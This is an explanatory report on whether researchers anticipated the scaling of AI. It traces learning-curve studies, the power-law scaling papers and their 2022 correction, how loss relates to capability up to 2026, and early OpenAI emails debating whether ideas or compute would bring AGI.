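# Was the scaling of AI foreseen? What researchers expected between 2015 and 2020, and what reaching AGI with little data would have meant

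## The scaling hypothesis and its rivals

The scaling hypothesis is the view that general intelligence emerges from simple, uniform neural networks once they have enough size, data and computing power. Its best-known test is OpenAI's GPT series of language models, released from 2018 onwards. The leading laboratories still bet on scale. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI scaling* that Anthropic's spending on computing was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling.

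Samborska recalls in *Scaling up* (Our World in Data, 2025) that for most of the field's history, many researchers expected capable AI to need a long series of scientific breakthroughs. This may well be true, but Samborska cites no survey or document for it, and memories of what a whole field thought are weak evidence. What did researchers expect between 2015 and 2020? And if they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do) to come from something other than scaling, what did they think it would come from?

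### Networks, data and compute

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights and the other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, which Samborska compares to knobs. Training sets them automatically. It starts with random values, runs examples through the network, measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that after enough repetitions, the early layers of an image network respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces, though no programmer specified either.

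The loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts data that it has not met in training. For a language model, the network reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Over n tokens the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

that is, the average penalty for having given too little probability to the token that really came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. Pretraining means lowering this number on a large mass of raw text before anyone has chosen a task for the model. It needs no human labels, because the text supplies its own answers.

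In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts and receives a reward, such as a game score, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The agent doesn't need to be given the right answers. In self-play, the agent plays against a copy of itself.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction, so C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Compute is also often given in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, and GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them.

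### From AlexNet to GPT-3

The modern period begins in 2012 with the image classifier AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network of 60 million parameters on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. In that year's ImageNet contest, each program had five guesses at what a picture showed. A variant of their network failed 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry.

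The London laboratory DeepMind then combined networks of this type with reinforcement learning. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent that was given only the pixels on the screen, the score and the available moves. With the same architecture and settings for seven Atari games, the agent beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

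In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol (Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017). It had first studied 30 million moves by expert human players, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that it started from random moves, played about five million games against itself, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017) described AlphaZero, a single algorithm that reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. Only the algorithm was general, since a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

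Also in 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design whose attention mechanism picks out the parts of a text that matter for the next prediction. OpenAI built its language models on it. According to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-1 (June 2018) had 117 million parameters and GPT-2 (February 2019) had 1.5 billion. GPT-2 could write coherent pages, and it could do some tasks without the further training that GPT-1 needed for each one.

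GPT-3 followed in May 2020, less than two years after GPT-1 and roughly 1,500 times its size. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) froze its parameters after pretraining and gave it tasks in plain text, usually with between 10 and 100 worked examples. Learning a task from a small number of examples like this is called few-shot learning. On a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score was higher than those of systems trained specifically for the quiz. On some other tests, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, GPT-3 did little better than chance.

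### The strong and the weak hypothesis

A few months after GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen distinguished two views in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The strong scaling hypothesis holds that, once there is an architecture that scales, training ever larger networks on ever more varied data is enough to produce sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all of that data at once. The weak scaling hypothesis, which Branwen ascribes to DeepMind, holds that size and compute are necessary, but that researchers must first find the right algorithms for separate components, somewhat like the brain's parts for memory, exploration and planning. Each component can grow large with few notable results until someone combines them.

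Both views leave room for invention, and they differ on how much is still needed. AlexNet is remembered for its size, but it also depended on a type of unit that trained six times faster than the traditional one in one test, and on a technique to keep the network from merely memorising its examples. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements to language-model training helped more at large amounts of compute than at small ones. A researcher who spent 2016 on new architectures may therefore have doubted scaling, or may have been looking for an architecture worth scaling.

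A third, competing view matters most for the safety debates of the time. It held that computers were already fast enough for AGI, or nearly so, and that only an algorithm was missing. This situation is called a hardware overhang. People who held this view expected that someone would find the algorithm, train it on a few games or examples, and have AGI, or something close to it, on a machine that many people could afford.

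Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, use "strong" and "weak" differently from Branwen. In their weak version, error falls along a predictable curve as compute grows, and in their strong version, new abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. Their distinction is useful, but this report uses the two words in Branwen's sense.

### Four things one might have anticipated

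To ask whether someone "anticipated scaling" is to ask at least four questions. A person could have believed any of these:

1. More data and compute help.
2. The gains follow a predictable curve.
3. Predicting broad data yields abilities that nobody trained for.
4. This is the main road to AGI, and worth betting a laboratory on.

Krizhevsky and colleagues stated the first in 2012, when they wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Hardly anyone in machine learning would have disagreed.

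The second is much more exact. The usual curve is a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. According to the short history in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), researchers studied improvement with more data as early as 1993 and had turned to parameters and compute by 2020. For the GPT-3 family, Branwen uses L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where L is the loss and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. This curve is dependable but very flat. Twice the compute lowers the loss by about 3%, ten times the compute lowers it by about 10%, and halving it would take nearly two million times the compute.

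Branwen's pretraining thesis gives a reason to expect new abilities from such a flat loss curve. A program that knows nothing about text has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers this to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits. After that, even tiny reductions in loss can reflect important improvements. For example, a model that always matches "she" to a woman's name beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. People reach about 0.7 bits, by Branwen's figures. According to the thesis, a model must learn whatever depends on causes, intentions and argument to remove the last fractions of a bit, because nothing simpler is left to learn.

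Branwen admits to having long found this unconvincing. There might not be enough of the necessary text, a model might just keep absorbing surface facts, or the architecture might stop improving at a poor level. All of these worries are compatible with the claim that more data helps, and the first two are compatible even with a smooth curve over the range that anyone had measured.

A case from early 2020 shows how a person could accept the first two claims and reject the others. LAMBADA is a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. The score had risen by 1.5% between two record-holding models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 17 billion. Brown and colleagues quote critics who concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". A person could reason this way without misreading the curve. They could accept that models improve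 steadily with size, but think the improvement so small that general abilities must come from somewhere else.

GPT-3 then scored 76% on LAMBADA with no examples, 8 points above the old record, and 86.4% with examples, which let the model infer that the answer had to be exactly one word. Examples cut accuracy by almost 20% in the smallest GPT-3 model but raised it by about 10% in the largest. A critic extrapolating from the 1.5% gain would have had no reason to expect that reversal.

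It is also possible to accept the third claim without fully accepting the fourth. Brown and colleagues had seen the new abilities and still wrote that pure prediction was "likely to hit limits". They proposed adding reinforcement learning, images and learning from human judgements. Later practice has partly followed these proposals. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use. Brown and colleagues did not hold the fourth claim in its purest form, though it would be odd to count them as sceptics of scaling for that reason.

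### Little data is not little compute

People who expected an alternative to scaling often spoke of learning from little data. Such learning could take little compute or a great deal of it, because data and compute are separate quantities.

On the single-insight view, a good enough algorithm would need little data or computing power, and would learn from modest experience, as a child seems to. The comparison with a child was reasonable. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that a young American child hears around 6 million words a year. At Samborska's rate of three words to four tokens, GPT-3 trained on about 225 billion words, which the child would need about 37,500 years to hear. Brown and colleagues list this poor sample efficiency (how much data a learner needs for a given level of skill) among the model's limitations.

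Self-play combines little human data with a great deal of compute. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but it played five million games against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for sixty years would finish about 220,000. Generating that much experience takes a lot of compute. Branwen cites OpenAI's estimate of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, about half of what GPT-3 took. It was still natural to read the absence of human games as a sign that the system needed few resources, and the World Economic Forum called the five million games "relatively modest" and mentioned the smaller computer.

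The GPT models used much data and much compute. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 thus differ by a factor of only two in compute, and in human data they stand at opposite ends. Someone who admired AlphaGo Zero in 2017 could have drawn the lesson that data hardly matters, or the lesson that compute matters enormously, and these lead to different forecasts of who could build AGI and at what price. (Much data with little compute is barely an option, since by the six-operations rule every token costs something for every parameter.)

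The later sections classify each piece of evidence, whether an email, a research programme or a survey answer, by which of the four claims the person behind it accepted, and by how much data and how much compute that person thought AGI would take.

### What would count as evidence

Branwen asks the sceptics of 2020, "Did you predict—in writing—capabilities like GPT-3?" It is fair to ask the enthusiasts too. The best evidence that someone held a view is a document dated before the result, with a prediction specific enough that it could have been wrong, by an author who then acted on it.

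Few documents meet every criterion. The remark by Krizhevsky and colleagues about faster GPUs has a date and precedes most of the results, but it does not say how much improvement to expect, and it is about images. Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues publicly for methods that exploit compute but names no model size or score. A forecast that scale would bring "new abilities" does not specify which abilities or when, so hardly any outcome could refute it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the same defect in their strong version of the scaling hypothesis. Branwen's essay is specific enough, but it came after GPT-3.

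Actions are harder to fake than written statements, because a laboratory that spends most of its budget on one very large training run gives up whatever else the money could have bought. But a laboratory may also buy computers for self-play, or because a rival has bought them, so the purchase alone does not show which of the four claims its leaders believed. Showing that a view was widely held also requires evidence from many people at more than one laboratory.

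## Published measurements of how performance grows with data and compute

Researchers plotted error against the amount of training data long before anyone used such plots to argue about AGI. Their papers show what a careful reader could have known in a given year, but not what that reader would have concluded.

### Learning curves before large neural networks

In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs published a method for extrapolating learning curves, which plot a program's error against the number of examples it has learned from. To save computer time, they trained each candidate program on small subsets of a database, fitted a power law that levels off at some remaining error, and used the fit to decide which candidate to train on the full database.

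In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained several programs on one small problem, choosing between words that people confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". They used up to a billion words of training text, and the programs were still improving at that size. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between inventing algorithms and collecting text. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues interpreted the 2001 results as an apparent power law.

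In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google built language models by counting short word sequences in up to two trillion words of text. Translation quality kept rising as the amount of text grew, and with enough text a crude method of handling unseen sequences worked nearly as well as a refined one. Two years later Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, also at Google, drew on this kind of experience in their essay "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" to argue that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.

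By 2009, two of the richest companies in the industry had publicly argued for more data over cleverer methods. But their models were essentially tables of counts, so a reader could accept every result and still have no reason to think that a bigger table would ever write an essay or do arithmetic.

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on more than 300 million labelled images, about 250 times as many as AlexNet had, and tested them on several other vision tasks. Performance rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. Only larger networks could make full use of the images.

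A logarithmic curve differs from a power law, in which each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the remaining error. The two look alike over a short range, but a logarithmic rise in accuracy can't continue forever because it would pass 100%. Hestness and colleagues described the conclusion that the curve was logarithmic as curious. In mid-2017, researchers agreed that more data helped but not on the shape of the curve.

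### Baidu's measurements, 2017

Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published the fullest study from before GPT-2 in December 2017. It covers machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they trained one or more of the best network designs of the time on portions of the training set. Each portion was about twice the size of the last, and the largest was at least hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For each portion they searched for the network size that did best on unseen data. The experiments used roughly 50 years of processor time.

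In all four fields the error followed a power law, ε = αm^β, where m is the number of training examples and the negative exponent β sets how steeply the error falls. Halving the error takes 2^(1/|β|) times as much data. Applied to the measured exponents, this gives very different bills:

| What the researchers measured | Exponent β | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Images: right label not among five guesses | −0.488 | 4 times |
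| Images: first guess wrong | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech: wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation: wrong tokens | −0.128 | about 220 times |
| Text: loss per character | −0.0936 | about 1,600 times |
| Text: loss per word | −0.0656 | about 39,000 times |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because they use different measures and the loss on text can't fall to zero. Still, theory had mostly predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1, and the exponents for language were much closer to zero. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need significantly more data to become significantly more accurate. Anyone using these numbers to decide where scale would help most would probably have chosen images or speech, but the general abilities came from language.

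Hestness and colleagues also found that two quite different designs of language network had almost exactly the same exponent. Better designs moved the whole curve down but did not make it steeper. They wrote that progress in network design often depends on "unreliable epiphany", and recommended larger datasets and more computation as a lower-risk complement. This was a public argument against waiting for a breakthrough algorithm, two and a half years before GPT-3. It was not conclusive, because they had compared only a few existing designs and an undiscovered one might still learn faster. They were also thinking about products and accuracy targets, and did not mention AGI.

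These results help explain why scaling could look like a failure to a competent experimenter. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio. One with 6 million parameters stopped at around 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed close to the trend up to much larger amounts of audio. A researcher who had only the smallest network would have correctly reported that more data no longer helped it. With fewer than about 25 pictures per class, the image networks did no better than guessing, so a small experiment could show no benefit from adding data. The largest networks sometimes did worse than the trend because they were hard to train, though more tuning could partly fix this.

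Hestness and colleagues expected a limit below which error would not fall, caused by mislabelled examples and unpredictability in the data. They had not reached it in any real application.

### OpenAI's measurements, January 2020

Baidu's curves were mainly about data. Jonathan Rosenfeld recalls in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) that researchers knew larger networks tended to do better, but nobody had a formula for how much better. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), by Rosenfeld and three colleagues, gives a formula for error as a joint function of network size and data, for both images and text. They used it to predict the error of large networks from that of small ones.

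Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then added compute. They trained transformers at OpenAI with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary and word positions) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted three power laws, each for the case in which the other two quantities are not holding the model back:

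- L ∝ N^(−0.076) for the number of parameters N,
- L ∝ D^(−0.095) for the number of training tokens D,
- L ∝ C^(−0.050) for compute C, if one spends it in the best way.

Doubling the parameters thus multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. The trends held over at least six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute, but only a little over two in data. The shape of the network had little effect. A model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers. On other kinds of text, such as books, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell as the loss on the training text fell.

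Larger models also needed fewer examples to reach a given loss. Increasing model size therefore gave some of the sample efficiency that many people hoped to get from a better algorithm instead.

### One curve, two readings

The formula that Branwen uses for the GPT-3 family, L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), has almost the same exponent. Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so its predicted loss is 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 1.73. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

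| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 2.06 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.84 | 6.3 |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 1.48 | 4.4 |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 10%, so the absolute reductions shrink as the loss falls. Adding 9 petaflop/s-days to go from 1 to 10 lowers the loss by 0.27, while adding 90,000 to go from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers it by only 0.17. To someone who measured progress by the loss, these were diminishing returns and a reason to look for a better algorithm.

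Others looked at the same numbers and saw that they followed a straight line when plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, as a power law does. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from this line at the upper end, although they noted that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss". A laboratory could fit the line with cheap models and predict the loss of an expensive one before paying for it, which most research bets do not allow.

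For GPT-3's training compute of 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the law that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020 gives a loss of about 1.76, within 2% of the value from the later formula. The agreement is partly luck, since the two formulas are based on different text and define compute slightly differently. But the largest model behind the January law had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, so applying it to GPT-3 was a long extrapolation.

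The curve could not settle the dispute because it did not show how useful a fall of 0.1 in the loss would be. Tom Brown, one of the ten people who measured the curve at OpenAI, was later first author of the GPT-3 paper. This is good evidence that at least a small group saw the curve as a reason to build larger models.

### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues made one important error, in how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. According to their fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the data only as C^0.27. By this fit, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

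Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. At DeepMind, they trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

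As a rule of thumb, the best training run for a given compute budget uses about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 used 1.7. Under the rule, the same compute would have trained a model of roughly 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, more than three times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to extrapolating from the early part of training runs, before the models had converged, which favoured large models trained briefly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) partly reconstructed the data behind the corrected rule and found that one of the published formulas did not fit them, but the equal-growth result held up in the replication. Laboratories now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta's LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 1,875 tokens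 per parameter.

In 2020, the leading believers in scale had a fit implying that the need for data would grow slowly. They were right to expect progress from scale but underestimated how much text it would take, so their approach was even further from learning with little data than they realised.

### What a loss value leaves out

By 2023, predicting loss had become an engineering task. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training started, using a curve fitted to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve was L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The prediction was very accurate.

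The formula predicts a model's loss, but it does not show that a model with a loss of 1.73 can pick up a task from a few examples, as GPT-3 could. The papers from 1993 to January 2020 therefore strongly support the claims that more data and compute help and that the gains follow a predictable curve. They give almost no support to the claims that broad prediction yields abilities nobody trained for, or that it is the main route to AGI. Kaplan and colleagues came closest to supporting these when they remarked that language can express the vast majority of reasoning tasks.

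It is still hard to predict from a model's loss what the model will be able to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). These are losses per token on held-out company code, so they can't be compared with GPT-3's 1.73 on ordinary text. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values, and writes of the abilities to expect at 0.68 to 0.70, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

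Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now at Anthropic, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly equal losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a combined index of abilities. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). These numbers give some support to anyone who held in 2017 that reinforcement learning would be essential, although here it was applied to a model already trained on an enormous amount of text.

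### The flat years and the fall of 2026

In late 2024 many observers concluded that scaling had stopped working. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collects press reports that recent large training runs had disappointed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that OpenAI's next big model had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed part of this, saying that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should and that Anthropic was using it to produce training data for a smaller model that was cheaper to sell.

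GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 to a poor reception, and GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 had. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports two explanations from people who thought the pause in scaling was temporary. Companies were short of chips, and they had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, so another giant pretraining run would have been a poor use of the chips they had. The 2026 figures favour this view over claims that pretraining had stopped working. Pretraining was still reducing loss, though GPT-4.5's loss was less than 4% lower than GPT-4's.

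For the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted OpenAI's 13 published losses against release dates in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Under a power law alone, we would expect the opposite. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the loss falls by a constant percentage, so the absolute drop shrinks slowly from year to year. Suppose training compute tripled every year, as OpenAI's spending on computing does by Epoch AI's estimate, and loss on OpenAI's code followed the GPT-3 exponent. Starting from 0.90, the loss would drop by about 0.046 in a year. The earlier trend was half as fast as that, and the recent one was more than three times as fast. To get a drop of 0.156 from compute alone, OpenAI would have needed about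 50 times as much compute in a single year. This calculation is rough, because the exponent comes from web text and nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on this code, but it suggests that something besides compute contributed to the drop.

METR's chart plots loss against date, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute. The chart covers years when OpenAI barely enlarged its pretraining runs, so the jump doesn't necessarily reflect a sudden burst of ideas. A LessWrong user, gw, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the jump is what one would expect if OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated ordinary research at once and then used computing capacity it already had. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to AI automating the work.

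There are also doubts about the measurement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The sample of held-out code is small, and the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made with GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. If they don't, the earlier slope, and therefore the factor of seven, may be misleading. But a change made in 2024 could hardly produce a bend in 2026, and Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact.

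The dates and losses of published models can't show how much scale and ideas each contribute, because newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, as Epoch AI's *algorithmic progress in language models* illustrates with 231 models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two by experiment. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on the combinations and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. By 2025, better text had made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient, and better models and training methods had made it 3.7 times as compute-efficient. These runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about a thirty-thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so they could have missed improvements that help only in large runs.

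Ideas have clearly mattered, but most of the measured gain in this experiment came from choosing and cleaning text, while people looking for the missing algorithm were searching elsewhere. Pachocki gives them some support, writing that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that everyone missed for years, and expects that AI could find many more as soon as 2027. Such insights could greatly reduce the compute needed for pretraining. But the insights behind the gains so far have made large training runs more productive, and laboratories have used the compute they saved to train better models on still more data.

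## OpenAI's internal emails, 2015 to 2018

Many emails by OpenAI's founders are now public, and they can show what the people who later bet on scale believed, beyond what a researcher could have known from published curves. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Musk left its board in February 2018 and sued his former partners in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails from the court papers and from two posts by OpenAI, and more came out as exhibits at the trial in spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide the merits of his claims, according to *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press report on WTOP News.

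The emails are dated, and several contain predictions specific enough to check. But the two sides released them to win an argument about money and control, and OpenAI redacted parts of its own selection. The technical emails also went to Musk, whose donations OpenAI needed. Someone asking a donor for computers has a reason to say that computers matter and that AGI is close, but much less reason to invent doubts. The passages in which Sutskever lists what OpenAI did not yet know how to do are therefore probably the most reliable. A private record would be better still, and Brockman had kept a journal since 2010. Lawyers questioned him about it at the trial, but Lopatto and Lawler (2026) report that he described it as jotted, disorganised thoughts that sometimes contradicted each other.

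### 2015 and 2016: money for people

In November 2015 Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. Neither figure came from an estimate of how much compute AGI would take. In February 2016 Altman told Musk that the budget had to rise because of salaries in the field and how fast Musk wanted to grow. The Verge lists that email among the exhibits in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

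The clearest technical statement of this period is an email from Sutskever on 19 February 2016. Musk had written that he was surprised how long the field was taking to "figure out concepts", and that linking many deep networks together sounded like at least a key part of the answer. Sutskever replied that researchers also had to solve unsupervised learning (learning from data without labels), transfer learning (using what one task has taught on another) and lifetime learning, and that they were doing "pretty badly with language". He thought AI was out of reach because key ideas were missing. Computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell. He wrote that top people produced the ideas, and that massive clusters of computers were well worth getting but "play a less important role".

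Sutskever accepted the first claim, that more compute helps, and rejected the fourth, that scale is the main road to AGI. He thought computers might already be fast enough, which left open the possibility of a hardware overhang. He had helped to train AlexNet, so he had as much reason as almost anyone to believe in scale. If he put ideas first in early 2016, it's unlikely that many researchers elsewhere were privately convinced of the strong scaling hypothesis.

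In September 2016, Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply OpenAI with computing worth $60 million at list prices over three years, and charge $10 million for it. He explained that the team wanted more certainty about capacity than donated spare computing time would give. At list prices, the computing came to $20 million a year, more than OpenAI's total income for 2016, which was about $13 million according to The Verge, citing the tax return. When Musk complained to colleagues that December that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up with DeepMind, he blamed the nonprofit structure and a lack of urgency, and did not mention compute.

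### June 2017: large experiments and self-play

The next technical letter in the archive, dated 12 June 2017, has a very different emphasis. Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that 95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly. He said OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs (the graphics processors used to train neural networks) within one or two months, or it could not finish its projects "even in theory".

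He also explained why laboratories now needed larger clusters. A large cluster used to let a laboratory run many experiments at once, but it could not speed up a single large experiment, so a university group could still compete with Google. Then several groups found ways to use hundreds of processors on a single experiment, which could now be 100 times larger than one machine allowed and take about the same time. As a result, the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

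So the two letters contradict each other less than they seem to. When clusters could only run more small experiments at once, it made sense to rank them below good ideas. Sutskever changed his mind after the technology had changed, and he could point to OpenAI's work on Dota 2, a video game played between two teams of five. Each experiment on the simpler one-against-one game already used over 1,000 processor cores, and adding more improved the result. The full game would need experiments at least ten times as large.

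In a section of the letter headed "Self play as a key path to AGI", Sutskever argued that agents who compete with each other always face opponents of exactly their own level, whether they are weak or superintelligent. They can only win by becoming cleverer, so the pressure to improve never ends. He also argued that a few simple rules can require an immensely complex strategy, so self-play produces "something out of nothing". The letter does not mention training on more text or images.

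This is a good argument about where a learner can get its training material, but it doesn't show that the learner would become generally intelligent. Competition rewards whatever wins the game, and winning at Dota doesn't require any knowledge of chemistry or law. To get general intelligence, researchers would need either a game that only a generally intelligent player could win, or a way to transfer skills from one game to other tasks. OpenAI was working on the second in a project the letter lists as "Rapid learning of new games". The team had built some simple methods for comparison, and Sutskever reported that "we're not where we want to be".

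### The argument of 12 July 2017

A month later Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an email headed "The business of building AGI", which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. It is the fullest argument about the route to AGI in the correspondence, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The past five years had shown that neural networks, among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, were right all along and had only lacked modern hardware.
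2. Breakthroughs have consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers can't keep everything in their heads and improve on it. If it takes less time, they use a bigger model.
3. The speed of the hardware therefore sets a limit on which breakthroughs are possible at a given time.
4. Hardware for deep learning will become ten times faster every year for four or five years.
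5. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment will use enough compute to produce AGI, if someone has the right algorithm.
6. Researchers will find that algorithm within another two to four years, by experimenting with this compute in a competitive simulation with many agents.

The whole forecast puts AGI between mid-2023 and mid-2025.

The second step is weaker than it looks. If researchers always run experiments for as long as they can bear to wait, then nearly all experiments take about a week, including the failures, so the fact that the successful ones took a week tells us little. Sutskever called the rule a statement about human psychology more than about AI. Scaling laws later gave laboratories a way around it by letting them use short experiments to plan training runs of weeks or months.

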